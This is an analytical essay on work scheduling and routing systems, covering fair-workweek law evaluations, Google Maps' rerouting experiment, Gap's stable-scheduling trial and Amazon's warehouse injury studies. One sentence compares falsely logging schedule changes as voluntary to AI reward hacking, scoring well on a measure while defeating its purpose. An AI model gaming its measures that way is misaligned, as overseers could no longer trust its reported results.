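The exemptions matter as much as the amount of extra pay. In Los Angeles, employers owe no extra pay if the worker asked for the change or volunteered to cover for an absent colleague. Chicago waives the extra pay for a change that both sides agree to in writing, provided the worker loses no hours (Lambert, Henly and colleagues, 2025, *How are Municipal-Level Fair Workweek Laws Playing Out on the Ground?*). Seattle waives it for workers who answer a group message about a colleague's missed shift. New York's fast-food law has the fewest exemptions.

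Exemptions like these let a student swap a Saturday without costing the shop anything. They also give a manager a reason to record the shop's own change as the worker's request. Kwon and Raman warn that a worker who badly needs the hours may go along with this, and that a real request and a forced one look the same in employers' records. Falsely recording a change as voluntary closely resembles what AI researchers call reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats its purpose.

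### Seattle and Emeryville

Most evaluations of scheduling laws use difference-in-differences. They measure how schedules changed for workers under the law, then subtract the change over the same period for similar workers elsewhere. This removes trends that affect both groups, such as a recession, but anything else that happened only where the law applied can bias the estimate. A company can avoid this problem by randomly assigning shops to a new policy, as Gap did in a trial of steadier schedules, but no city has used random assignment to introduce its law.

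Harknett and colleagues compared workers at large chains in Seattle with workers for the same employers in other big cities, from a year before Seattle's scheduling law to two years after. The share with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 11 percentage points relative to the comparison group. The share reporting cancelled shifts fell by 7 points, and the share reporting changes of timing fell by 9. Almost half of the workers covered by the law still reported less than two weeks' notice.

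Seattle also provides the best evidence that better schedules improve health. Relative to workers elsewhere, the share reporting good sleep rose by 11 percentage points, the share who were at least "pretty happy" rose by 7, and the share with any of six kinds of material hardship fell by 10. Psychological distress did not change significantly. This is stronger evidence than an association, because the schedules changed by law rather than by the workers' choice. But the sleep effect looks too large for advance notice alone to explain. As many people gained good sleep as gained two weeks' notice, so nearly everyone who gained notice would have had to go from sleeping badly to sleeping well. Fewer last-minute schedule changes may have helped other workers, and the true effect may be smaller than the estimate. Harknett and colleagues also had little data from before the law, so it is hard to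 check whether these outcomes were already following a different trend in Seattle.

In *The Effects of the Emeryville Fair Workweek Ordinance on the Daily Lives*, Ananat, Gassman-Pines and Fitz-Henley (2022) recruited about one in six of the retail and food workers with young children in Emeryville, a small city near San Francisco. Some worked for businesses large enough to fall under the city's scheduling law, and the rest worked for smaller ones in the same industries. The parents gave 6,059 daily reports on their work and family life during three periods before and after the law took effect. Following the same parents over time controls for lasting differences between them, and people report more reliably on today than on last month.

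The law lowered the chance of a schedule change on any given day by 4 percentage points, or about one fewer change every 25 days. Parents worked fewer but longer days, so their total hours stayed about the same. They had less trouble sleeping, though the study found no effect on mood. The before-and-after analysis included only 78 parents, and a parent with a toddler probably benefits more from advance notice than a single 20-year-old does. Still, two studies using different methods found better sleep.

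### Five laws compared

Schneider and colleagues pooled 14 rounds of the Shift Project's survey, which covered 87,123 workers from March 2017 to November 2023. For each of the scheduling laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Chicago and Philadelphia, they compared covered workers with workers in the same industries in places that had no such law. They then aligned the five comparisons by the date each law took effect and averaged them, weighting each law equally. The table's last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the study's standard errors.

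| Outcome | Before the law | Estimated effect | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 points | +7 to +19 |
| Clopening in the past month | 45% | −8 points | −13 to −3 |
| Change of timing in the past month | 65% | −7 points | −12 to −1 |
| Cancelled shift in the past month | 15% | −3 points | −7 to +2 |
| On-call shift in the past month | 24% | −1 point | −5 to +2 |
| Usual weekly hours | 33.6 | −0.4 hours | −1.8 to +1.0 |

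The results for notice and clopenings held up in every version of the analysis that Schneider and colleagues ran. The effect on timing changes lost statistical significance under some other weightings of the data. The effects on cancelled and on-call shifts were not significant. The effect on cancellations remains uncertain because they were uncommon to begin with, so a fall of 3 percentage points would be about a sixth of them, much the same proportion as for clopenings.

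Most of these laws make employers pay more for cancelling a shift than for changing its time, so if the payments were driving behaviour, cancellations should have fallen at least as clearly as timing changes. One explanation is that employers often didn't pay, which would leave them little reason to keep a shift. Lambert and colleagues surveyed 1,781 workers in and around Chicago, Seattle and New York City, asking what happened the last time a manager changed their shift. Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers’ and managers’ experiences with Fair Workweek laws can inform enforcement* reports that about 60% of workers covered by the laws got extra pay for an added, extended or closely spaced shift, well above the rate for nearby workers who weren't covered. For cancelled or shortened shifts, however, the Shift Project's review reports that covered and uncovered workers received compensation at similar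 rates. Lambert and colleagues had no data from before the laws, so the two groups may already have differed.

The same study seems to contradict Schneider and colleagues about New York. Lambert and colleagues found that the improvement in notice came mainly from Seattle, while Schneider and colleagues found the largest effect in New York, at 25 points. The results probably differ because the studies covered different workers. Schneider and colleagues counted only New York's fast-food workers, who are entitled to 14 days' notice. Lambert and colleagues included its retail workers, whose separate law requires only 72 hours.

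### Los Angeles in two sets of records

Los Angeles's retail scheduling law took effect in April 2023, and two teams have evaluated it. Bruey and colleagues used the Shift Project's survey to compare retail workers in the city with those in parts of California that had no such law. Kwon and Raman used the seven chains' scheduling records, which cover about 21,000 stores, 175 of them in Los Angeles.

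Both studies found that workers got more notice of their shifts. In the survey, the share of workers with less than two weeks' notice fell by 18 percentage points compared with the rest of the state. In the employers' records, notice rose by 1.3 days per shift, and the share of shifts with less than 14 days' notice fell from 49.9% to 34.8%. The minimum wage also rose three months after the law, which might have affected schedules too, but Kwon and Raman found that a similar rise a year earlier had made no difference to notice.

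The survey shows a 32-point drop in clopenings, four times the average for the five earlier laws, but the employers' records show no change. Differences in definition may explain some of this. The survey asks whether a worker has had any clopening in the past month, while the records measure what share of a worker's consecutive shifts were less than ten hours apart. The seven chains may also differ from other shops. But the survey's analysis rests on 1,478 retail workers across California, only some of them in the city, and the Shift Project acknowledges that its estimates are imprecise. The records are the better guide for these chains, and the 32-point drop should not be taken as the law's typical effect.

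Kwon and Raman also checked whether start times and weekly hours became more consistent from week to week, and found no improvement. A shop can comply fully by giving a cook two weeks' notice of each schedule, even if she works Monday morning, Thursday night and all of Sunday one week and three different days the next. For workers, advance notice is an incomplete proxy for a manageable schedule. The founding study's comparisons don't show how much of the harm comes from short notice and how much from changing hours, so it isn't clear how much a law that improves only notice can help.

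None of the seven chains changed the scheduling tool's algorithm, forecasts or planning horizon because of the law, although most scheduling products advertise help with labour rules. The improvement came from managers, who presumably made fewer late edits. These employers left the program's objective unchanged and put the cost of overriding the program on the managers who do it.

### Fewer hours or fewer jobs?

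Business groups predicted that employers would respond by offering less work. When Colorado considered a similar law, its restaurant association said that 92% of restaurants were likely to cut employees' hours. The Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce called predictive scheduling "restrictive scheduling" that would reduce flexibility for staff as well as employers.

Most of the evidence suggests that scheduling laws did not cause large losses of pay, hours or jobs. Schneider and colleagues found no cuts in wages or benefits. Kwon and Raman found no evidence in Los Angeles of shorter hours, more part-time staff, less hiring or higher turnover. Pickens and Sojourner (2025), in *Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Labor Market Outcomes*, found no effect on fast-food employment in New York City. An ineffective law would also leave employment unchanged, but schedules improved most in New York, so the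 result is some evidence that a law can improve schedules without reducing employment.

The most unfavourable evaluation is Aaron Yelowitz's 2022 working paper, *Predictive Scheduling Laws Do Not Promote Full-Time Work*. According to the Shift Project's summary, Yelowitz used the Current Population Survey and found that laws in San Francisco, Seattle, New York City and Oregon raised the share of workers in part-time jobs by 9 percentage points. Most of the increase was among people who wanted full-time work. The Shift Project objects that Yelowitz couldn't accurately identify which workers the laws cover, because the data required him to assume that people work in the city where they live.

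That objection is weaker than it looks, because mixing up covered and uncovered workers at random usually makes an effect look smaller and so can't easily explain a large one. The average hours in the five-law study don't rule out Yelowitz's result either. If 9% of workers dropped from 40 hours a week to 30, average hours would fall by 0.9, which is well inside the plausible range. Better evidence against a rise in part-time work of that size comes from Los Angeles, where part-time workers' share of scheduled hours did not rise detectably in the seven chains. But Los Angeles was not one of Yelowitz's four places, and something else that happened in those places could have produced the increase. It is therefore still unclear whether the earlier laws increased part-time work.

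Anne Gruber's 2026 study of Oregon's scheduling law, also summarized by the Shift Project, found no overall effect on employment or hours. In some of its models, though, men's employment, hours and earnings rose slightly in grocery and food businesses while women's fell, especially among new hires. Suggested reasons are that managers consider men easier to schedule within the rules and that men may be more willing to accept late changes that break the law. Gruber could not exclude all the workers whom the law doesn't cover. If the result is real, some women have lost work because of a law meant partly to help mothers plan their weeks, and an average of zero would hide that harm.

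An earlier version of Kwon and Raman's study found that new hiring at three large employers in Philadelphia fell 12%, with no change in total hours worked. Philadelphia's law may have been working as written, since it requires employers to offer hours to existing staff first. That helps a cashier who wants more shifts but makes it harder for someone else to find a first job. The law also took effect during the Covid-19 pandemic, which disrupted hiring everywhere, so Kwon and Raman dropped Philadelphia and Chicago from the final version.

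No evaluation has found that the laws gave workers more hours, though that was one of their aims. The rule on offering hours to existing staff is easy to satisfy. In Los Angeles, an employer can post a notice and hire someone new 72 hours later.

Less is known about the costs to businesses. Kwon and Raman had no data on sales, profits or the time managers spend on compliance, and the chains they studied have legal departments that a smaller company would lack. The evidence on workers is also limited, because the Seattle study, the five-law study and the Los Angeles survey all come from the Shift Project and rely on the same adverts. A before-and-after comparison would cancel out a constant bias in who answers, but not a bias that changed when the law arrived, for instance if a publicity campaign made workers more aware of their schedules. The increase in notice is the safest finding, since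 it also appears in employers' records.

### Enforcement and the Starbucks settlement

The five laws in Schneider and colleagues' study have similar provisions but had very different results. Two-week notice rose by 25 points in New York City and by 5 in Philadelphia. Clopenings fell by 15 points in New York and by 2 in Chicago, where timing changes and cancellations rose slightly. Chicago's law took effect in July 2020, and the city delayed some enforcement. In Oregon, researchers who interviewed 98 workers concluded that the law was broadly ineffective, partly because employers exploited its ambiguities.

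Schneider and colleagues think New York did better because it enforces its law more strongly, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for this. New York could also have done better because its law has fewer exceptions, or because the study covers only fast-food workers there.

Enforcement is hard because most cities wait for complaints. A worker has to know the rules and be willing to report the employer, and the city then has to compare published schedules with time-clock records. In New York's largest case, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began investigating in 2022 after dozens of complaints about several Starbucks shops, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams, DCWP Announce $38 Million Settlement With Starbucks* (2025). The department extended the investigation to every Starbucks in the city after company data and reports from hundreds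 of employees pointed to a wider problem.

The city found more than half a million violations since 2021 at over 300 Starbucks locations. Most employees had never received a regular schedule. Starbucks had routinely cut people's hours by more than 15%, and had kept workers in part-time jobs against their wishes while hiring new workers. The city's announcement doesn't mention scheduling software, and the law holds the employer responsible whether a person or software drew up the schedule.

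In the December 2025 settlement, Starbucks agreed to pay $38.9 million, including more than $35.5 million for over 15,000 workers. Most hourly employees receive $50 for each week worked between July 2021 and July 2024. The Associated Press' *Starbucks to settle with over 15,000 New York City workers* (2025) describes the payment as settling claims, so no court has tested the city's count of violations. The case ended two years after Schneider and colleagues' last survey, so it can't explain the improvement they measured in New York, but the city had reached other large settlements before it.

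Starbucks's $39 million settlement works out to about $78 for each of half a million violations. New York's premiums run from $10 for a change of timing to $100 for a clopening, so the settlement cost Starbucks about as much per violation as the higher premiums would have. The comparison is rough, because some violations, such as never giving a worker a regular schedule, have no set premium, and the company also bore legal costs and bad publicity. But an employer that considered only the money and thought it might never be caught would have had little reason to comply.

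Los Angeles is even more lenient with employers. A worker there must notify the employer of a violation in writing and allow 15 days to fix it before filing a complaint with the city.

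## Experiments on live systems: Google Maps and Gap stores

A company that runs a routing or scheduling system can change it for some people, or on some days, and measure the effects. This can provide better evidence than simulations or comparisons between cities. Google tested Google Maps this way in ten American cities, and the clothing retailer Gap let academic researchers do the same with work schedules in 28 stores.

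### A penalty on a hundred stretches of road

In June 2026 the journal Nature Cities published Google's study, *Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions*. According to Arora and Kreidieh's summary for Google, the team picked ten large cities with heavy congestion and good traffic data, and chose roughly 100 road segments in each that were regular bottlenecks or very crowded at peak times. On some days, Google Maps treated these segments as worse than they really were when it compared routes. If a driver's usual route included one of them, the app suggested another route with a similar travel time on similar types of road. This changed the directions for fewer than 2% of the trips Google observed.

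The penalty works like the toll in the invented city with the highway and the side street, except that drivers neither see nor pay it. Simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues had suggested that as more drivers use navigation apps, the apps crowd traffic onto fewer roads, so spreading some of that traffic out was a natural thing to try. Google diverted drivers only where the alternative route took about as long, which reduced the risk of losing users to a rival.

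### Why Google switched whole cities

Companies usually test a change by giving it to randomly chosen users and comparing them with the rest. For a routing change, this comparison can give the wrong answer because drivers who keep their old route benefit when others leave it.

Suppose 1,000 cars use a bottleneck that takes 10 + n/100 minutes for n cars, so each trip takes 20 minutes. An app diverts 200 of them to a road that always takes 21 minutes. The bottleneck now takes 18 minutes, and the average for all 1,000 drivers falls to 18.6. But a researcher who compared the two groups would find that the diverted drivers took three minutes longer than the others, and might conclude that the diversions had made traffic worse.

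Google instead ran a six-month switchback experiment, turning the penalties on for a whole city one day and off the next, and compared the two kinds of day. Li, Johari and Kuang (2023), in *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion*, explain that this helps because everyone is in the same condition at any time. In the example, the researcher would compare an average of 20 minutes with one of 18.6 and get the right answer. Alternating days also protects against gradual changes, such as rising fuel prices, because they affect both kinds of day about equally.

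This method produces a much smaller sample. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021), which deals with congestion on computer networks, points out that analysts usually treat all the activity in one interval as connected, so each interval supplies about one data point. Over six months, a city with millions of trips would therefore supply only about 130 data points, one per weekday, half of them with the penalties on. Google's team used a statistical model that estimates the effect in each city and hour partly from the results in the others, which helps make up for the small number of days.

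Switchbacks also give biased results if one day's treatment affects the next. Traffic jams mostly clear overnight, but a driver who discovers a good detour on Tuesday may take it again on Wednesday, when the penalty is off. That would make the measured effect too small.

A slower response could make the estimate too optimistic. Alexandre Bayen, a co-author of the study, raised this problem in an interview with the news site SFGate, which Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) quotes at length. He said that if rerouting works too well, more people will start driving and the congestion will return, and that the team had "only operated at the margin" for that reason. The experiment can't show whether a small improvement would avoid this effect, since people who start driving because the roads have improved over several months will drive on both kinds of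 day.

### Slightly faster traffic

On the penalized segments, driving speeds rose by about 2%, and the rate of fuel use fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. Across all the affected roads, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the morning and afternoon peaks. According to SFGate, the largest gains were in cities such as Los Angeles, where speeds rose by about 4.6% after the team targeted highways.

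An individual driver would hardly notice a speed increase of 0.35%, which saves about four seconds on a twenty-minute trip. The result matters because so many people benefit, including those who don't use the app, and because Google changed so few trips to achieve it. Michael Manville, a professor of urban planning at UCLA who had no part in the study, called it a "pretty nice empirical illustration of a longstanding idea."

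The climate benefit is less clear. SFGate reports a saving of about 1,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly the emissions of 200 vehicles. Arora and Kreidieh give potential savings of thousands of tons per city. The two figures may cover different things, but they differ enough that the changes in speed are the more reliable result.

All these outcomes concern vehicles, and Arora and Kreidieh's summary has no results on noise, crashes or the opinions of people who live along the roads. The rule about similar types of road should have kept most diverted drivers from leaving a highway for a residential street, but the summary doesn't give separate figures for residential streets. In Atlanta, traffic moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the city. Each took a smaller share of the extra cars, and traffic kept flowing well. This was a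 clear success by Google's measures, but people living beside those roads had more cars passing their homes.

Google designed the experiment and ran it on its own product. Only Google can change the app's directions, so no outsider could have run the experiment or can repeat it. SFGate asked whether Google had told the cities or the rerouted drivers about the experiment, and the company declined to comment.

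### Seven changes to Gap's schedules

Williams, Lambert and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales*, studied whether a retailer could give its staff steadier schedules without losing money. Gap, foundations and the Center for Popular Democracy, a campaign group, helped fund the research.

Gap's existing system was typical of retail. Head office gave each store a weekly budget of working hours based on forecast sales, and software divided those hours among the staff according to their stated availability. The software ignored differences in skill, and managers couldn't copy a good schedule from one week to the next without overriding the software. A manager who exceeded the budget could expect an email to the whole district with the store's name highlighted in red.

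The researchers tested new practices in three San Francisco stores in 2015. Before the main trial began, Gap adopted two of them in all its American stores. It required two weeks' notice of schedules, and it abolished on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they started. On-call shifts disappeared at once, because Gap changed the software so that managers could no longer enter them. The notice rule depended on managers and took longer to establish. Three stores that kept losing their managers rarely complied, but the others published 90% of their schedules on time in the first three quarters of 2016.

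Since every store had these two rules, the trial measured the effect of adding five more practices:

- Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager.
- Each store set standard start and end times for its shifts.
- Managers tried to give each person the same days and times every week.
- A core group of part-time workers received a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
- Gap paid for extra staff at times when the researchers' analysis predicted that this would raise sales.

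The main trial ran from November 2015 to August 2016 in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen stores adopted the five practices and nine did not. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random and kept the three trial-run stores in the treatment group. Managers decided whether to take part before they knew their group, and only two refused. Apart from the ban on on-call shifts, the scheduling software was unchanged. Managers in the treatment stores usually overrode part or all of the schedule it produced, so the experiment tested different rules for the people who edit schedules, not a new objective for the software.

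### Somewhat steadier hours

Schedules improved slightly. The first two rows of the table come from company records and compare weeks when the practices were in effect with all other weeks. The last two rows come from a survey at the end of the trial and compare the two groups of stores.

| Measure | With the practices | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 41% | 46% |
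| Shifts at the same time of day, out of 16 a month | nearly 10 | about 9 |
| Part-time staff who could easily predict their weekly hours | 71% | 63% |
| Staff with some say over which days they worked | 75% | 66% |

By the last quarter of the trial, weekly hours also varied less in the treatment stores. For a typical part-time worker, this was equivalent to one fewer unexpected gain or loss of a full shift every six weeks. Over the whole trial, workers in these stores were no more likely to work the same days each week.

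In 2019 the researchers reported that the practices had also improved workers' health, including their sleep. This agrees with the findings from Seattle and Emeryville, but it is weaker evidence than the sales figures because it comes from questionnaires. About half the staff answered each of the two surveys, and only 290 people answered both. A third of the workforce had been with Gap for less than six months, so those who stayed long enough to answer twice were probably not typical. Respondents also knew whether their store had adopted the new practices, and may have answered more positively if it had.

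### Higher sales

The 2018 report found that the five practices raised median sales by 7%, in an industry where companies often work hard to raise sales by 1% or 2%. Williams and colleagues estimated that the practices brought in $2.9 million in extra revenue over 35 weeks, while the additional staff cost about $31,200. They had no good estimate of the time people spent introducing the practices.

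The later journal article, *Doing Well by Doing Good* (Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), reports a smaller gain. According to Equitable Growth's summary, *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, sales rose by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, so sales per hour of work rose by 5.1%. Kesavan and colleagues compared stores by the group they had been assigned to, whether or not their managers followed through. Otherwise the practices could get credit for the effect of unusually good managers, who may be more likely to carry them out. The lower figure is more reliable, and it would still be a large gain for a shop.

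There were only nine comparison stores, so a bad year at a few of them could make the treatment stores look better. The design also doesn't show which of the five practices raised sales. Thirteen of the 19 treatment stores received extra staff, which can raise sales on its own, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gain because total labour went down. The researchers also held launch meetings and monthly focus groups in the treatment stores, and this attention may have helped. A sceptic could reasonably doubt that such small changes in schedules raised sales so much.

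Williams and colleagues attribute the improvement to experienced staff staying. Overall turnover didn't change, but the people who left treatment stores had worked there almost 11 months less on average. Longer-serving staff also had the largest reductions in week-to-week variation. They know where the stock is, while a new colleague may tell a customer that a jumper has sold out when it is lying in a fitting room. Kesavan and colleagues credit greater effort and less lateness. All these explanations could be true, and the trial wasn't designed to separate them.

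If they are right, Gap's scheduling objective was misspecified by Gap's own standard, which was profit. The system closely tracked wages, which appear on a weekly bill, but did not measure the sales a store lost when a good employee resigned. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards managers for what it can easily count.

### Trouble from head office

Williams and colleagues found in Gap's records that changes in the number of visitors explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in the hours worked at a store, though retailers usually blame unstable schedules on unpredictable customer traffic. An earlier study of another retailer had produced the same figure.

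In interviews every two weeks, managers blamed much of the rest on head office. One expected a delivery of 250 boxes and received 11. Another had to redo the shop window three times in a week because promotions kept changing. Visits by senior executives were especially disruptive. One manager, given four days' notice of a visit, added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. Another spent 70 hours preparing for a visit that never happened.

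The interviews don't show how much of the remaining 70% came from head office. Some of it came from employees who called in sick or couldn't work as planned, and some had causes that nobody recorded. But the interviews do explain why better forecasts of customer demand would solve only part of the problem. If the marketing department moves a sale from Friday to Wednesday, the manager has to rewrite even an excellent schedule that a program produced two weeks ahead, and then phone the staff, which the people who moved the sale don't have to do.

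This also helps explain why a profitable change might not spread. Gap's human resources department had sponsored the trial, but it didn't control deliveries, promotions or executives' travel. Williams and colleagues warned that adopting the practices company-wide might require new scheduling software. Cutting an hour saves money the same week, while the benefits of keeping experienced staff build slowly and appear in someone else's budget. When the study ended, Gap reduced its notice period from two weeks to ten days, even though most stores had managed two weeks. Other retailers were also slow to follow, and short notice was still common in the chains that Kwon and Raman studied years later.

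### When the two sides really conflict

Drivers using Google Maps and workers at Gap benefited from changes that also improved results the companies cared about. These findings are encouraging, although both teams had looked for such changes. Google diverted drivers only to routes that took about as long, and Williams and colleagues picked practices that store managers considered feasible. Both systems also had waste to correct, since drivers were delaying each other and Gap was losing experienced staff. A company can leave everybody better off by correcting such waste, but after that, one side can gain only if the other loses.

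In the invented city, cutting the side street's traffic from 2,000 cars to 1,000 helps residents and drivers alike, and no driver's trip gets longer, so nobody has a reason to object. Below 1,000 cars, drivers begin to lose time. Removing the next hundred adds only 100 minutes to their total driving time and spares the residents 1,000, so even a company that cared mainly about its users might agree to it for the sake of good relations with the town. Each further hundred adds more driving time than the last. Going from 600 cars to 500 adds 900 minutes, which is still less than the residents gain, but the change would look like a failure in an experiment that measured only driving time.

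Some residents are already asking for changes of this kind. Communications of the ACM reports that Mitch Bolinsky, a state legislator in western Connecticut, has proposed requiring app developers to remove small local roads such as Hall Lane from their routing. Where such a road does save time, removing it would lengthen some drivers' trips. Google's experiment can't show how to weigh that lost time against a quieter street, because it did not include a value for quiet.

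At Gap, the conflict was over hours. The researchers had hoped to make schedules more consistent and predictable, give workers more say, and give more work to those who wanted it. They achieved the first three aims to some degree, but not the fourth for most staff. About half of the part-time workers who answered the final survey wanted more hours, yet the average schedule was about an hour a week shorter under the new practices. Some workers also chose to give up hours by handing shifts to colleagues through the app. The reduced labour counts as a saving for the store, but workers who wanted those hours lost pay.

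The 77 workers with a soft guarantee did better, with their average week rising from 21 hours to 26, apparently without taking work from their colleagues. But adding a shift costs an employer a day's wages, while making an existing shift regular can cost nothing. Gap paid for extra staff only where the researchers predicted higher sales.

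## Amazon's injury records and internal studies of warehouse pace

Between 2020 and 2022, several teams inside Amazon studied whether a faster pace of warehouse work causes more injuries, and they reached different conclusions. Most of what outsiders know about these studies comes from *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), a report by the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it under the chairman, Bernie Sanders, a frequent critic of Amazon, and it presents a one-sided case against the company.

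The committee staff also worked from partial records. Over 18 months they interviewed 135 workers and collected more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos from them. Amazon supplied 285 documents, nearly half of them training materials for first-aid staff, and no emails. Only eight dealt with the internal studies, and Amazon handed those over after the committee staff had found them mentioned in testimony from a safety case in Washington State. The committee staff therefore know some of the research only from later summaries and never saw the underlying data. According to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, Amazon calls the report selective and outdated, and says it gave the committee thousands of pages of information. The passages from Amazon's own documents are the most useful part of the report because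 employees wrote them for colleagues rather than for the investigation.

### Injury rates

American employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid, or that leads to time off, lighter duties or a transfer. The injury rate is the number of recorded injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time workers work in a year. In 2023 the rate was 6.54 at Amazon's warehouses and 4.8 across all American warehouses. The second figure includes Amazon, which is large enough to pull it up. The Senate HELP Committee's staff compared Amazon with the other warehouses alone and found that its rate was nearly double theirs in every year from 2017 to 2023.

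Amazon prefers to compare itself with warehouses that have at least 1,000 employees, which report more injuries than smaller ones.

| Year | Amazon, all warehouses | All companies, large warehouses only |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9.01 | 5.8 |
| 2020 | 6.59 | 5.5 |
| 2021 | 7.64 | 6.7 |
| 2022 | 6.97 | 6.8 |
| 2023 | 6.54 | 5.4 |

By this measure, Amazon was close to average in 2022 and 21% above it in 2023. The staff object that only 168 of the 419 Amazon warehouses in the data are that large. Those 168 also employ nearly 80% of everyone who works in an American warehouse of that size, so the average largely reflects Amazon's own injury rate.

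Warehouse size could still matter. If Amazon's large warehouses had the company's average rate, other companies' large warehouses would need a rate of only about 1 to bring the average down to 5.4, which is hard to believe. Either Amazon's large warehouses are safer than its small ones, or the government survey behind the 5.4 doesn't match the companies' own filings. Comparing Amazon's large warehouses with other companies' large ones would be a fairer test, but the staff compared warehouses of all sizes.

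Amazon also told The Nation (2024) that the industry average is inaccurate because competitors report their injuries under different codes. This would help Amazon's case if competitors filed their more dangerous sites under another industry, but the effect would have to be very large to explain a twofold gap. Mistakes in Amazon's own records may make its rate look too low. The Senate HELP Committee's interim report *Peak Seasons, Peak Injuries* (2024) counts recordkeeping violations at at least 20 Amazon sites since July 2019. The committee suspects that the company's first-aid clinics keep some serious injuries out of the records by not sending people to a doctor.

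Amazon's injury rate fell by about 10% between 2017 and 2023. The fall from 2019 to 2023 was larger, at 27%, because 2019 was an unusually bad year, with a rate 24% higher than in 2017. In 2021 Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. *Failure to Deliver* (2025), by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, used Amazon's federal filings to calculate that the 2024 rate was still more than 80% above that goal. Serious injuries were nearly twice as common at Amazon as at other warehouses, and 38% of Amazon's workers were in buildings where the injury rate had risen since 2023.

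Amazon reports that its worldwide injury rate in 2025 was 14% lower than a year earlier and 43% lower than six years earlier. Injuries that led to time off work fell by 70% over the same six years. That last figure can mislead because it leaves out injured workers whom Amazon moves to lighter duties without time off. The Nation reports that the National Employment Law Project, a campaign group, found 5.1 injuries per 100 workers that led to lighter duties at Amazon, compared with 1.6 at other warehouses. The rate for all recordable injuries is a better guide because moving people to lighter duties does not lower it.

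A high injury rate doesn't show that pace is the cause, because Amazon's warehouses also have long shifts, repetitive tasks and many people who are new to the work. Sanders's letter opening the investigation, reprinted in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, puts staff turnover at 150% a year.

The company's busiest weeks do not isolate the effect of speed either. During the 2019 Prime Day sale, Amazon's internal figures peaked at more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers, and just under 45 injuries of any kind, including bruises and small cuts. But the sale also brought longer shifts, and Amazon has often been short of staff at such times. The interim report takes the figure of 45 to mean that almost half of the company's warehouse workers were injured, which is almost certainly a misreading. The graph plots weekly injuries on the same scale as the industry's yearly average,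 so 45 is the number of injuries per 100 workers if a whole year were as bad as that week. The week itself would have had about 0.9 injuries per 100 full-time workers.

### Project Soteria

In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the total injury rate at Amazon's warehouses suddenly fell to 40% below its 2019 level. Amazon set up Project Soteria to find out why and how to keep injuries down. The team analysed about 4 million data points on roughly 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. It estimated how the risk of injury was related to 42 variables, including orders, staffing, the weight people lifted, written warnings and past injuries.

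Amazon had changed several policies that spring. Normally, software flagged the slowest 5% of workers in a job for a written warning. In early March the company stopped monitoring rates, and about two weeks later it paused the warnings. It also allowed unlimited unpaid time off until 1 May.

Soteria found that injuries were most strongly associated with the number of orders at a site, the number of items a worker handled per hour and the total weight the worker lifted. In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning for slowness and more than doubled after a second or final one. The team suspected that stress and fear of dismissal were responsible and concluded that pausing the warnings had helped reduce injuries. Workers told Senate HELP Committee staff that pressure to keep up led them to skip safety steps, such as using a ladder properly or asking for help with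 a heavy item. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of neglect.

The higher risk after a warning has other possible explanations. Warnings go to slow workers, who may be slow because they are new or because a shoulder already hurts. Such workers might report an injury a few weeks later with or without a warning. The pause is better evidence in one respect, because it applied to everyone, whether or not they were struggling. But the pandemic was changing much else about the work at the same time, including the rules on time off. Soteria's model was meant to separate these influences, but outsiders cannot judge how well it did so without the data.

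The team also studied flexible time, meaning paid or unpaid time off that workers could take without fear of losing their jobs. For an average full-time employee, every 15 extra hours lowered the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%. In October 2020 the team warned that cutting unpaid time off from 40 hours to 26 would raise injury reporting by 25%. The first estimate implies a rise of only about 16%, so neither number should be taken as precise.

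These estimates cover only reported injuries. Someone with unpaid time left can rest a sore back at home without reporting it to the first-aid clinic, so part of the reduction may be in reporting rather than in injuries. People with none left may also have used it up because they were already in pain. An undated Amazon document on a related project also raises the possibility that people with little unpaid time left are more prone to injury whatever job they do.

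The team asked Amazon's leaders to keep the pause in warnings while it continued its research, and apparently also to test new time-off policies at some sites. The leaders refused and wanted more detailed proposals that would make the work safer without slowing it down or endangering "the ability to deliver on time to customers."

In August 2020 Soteria suggested warning the slowest 3% of workers instead of the slowest 5%. Amazon told members of Congress that it made this change when it resumed the warnings that October, but it has since gone back to 5%. The committee's staff conclude that Amazon provided no evidence of adopting any of Soteria's recommendations, but their own account of this temporary change contradicts that conclusion.

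### From fewer injuries to more picks

After the refusal, Soteria worked towards a different objective. It had set out to recommend policies that would reduce injuries. In its August 2020 report it looked for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while "keeping injury likelihood below certain threshold levels." Injury had moved from the objective function to the constraints:

maximize r(x) subject to p(x) ≤ p₀,

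where x stands for the company's policies, r for items handled per hour, p for the likelihood of injury and p₀ for the highest likelihood allowed.

Treating safety as a constraint can protect people well if the limit is strict, but Soteria's new aim was to find the highest rate that would keep injuries at their existing level. If a policy made the work safer, Amazon could raise the rate until injuries returned to their old level, whereas under the original aim the same policy would have left fewer people hurt.

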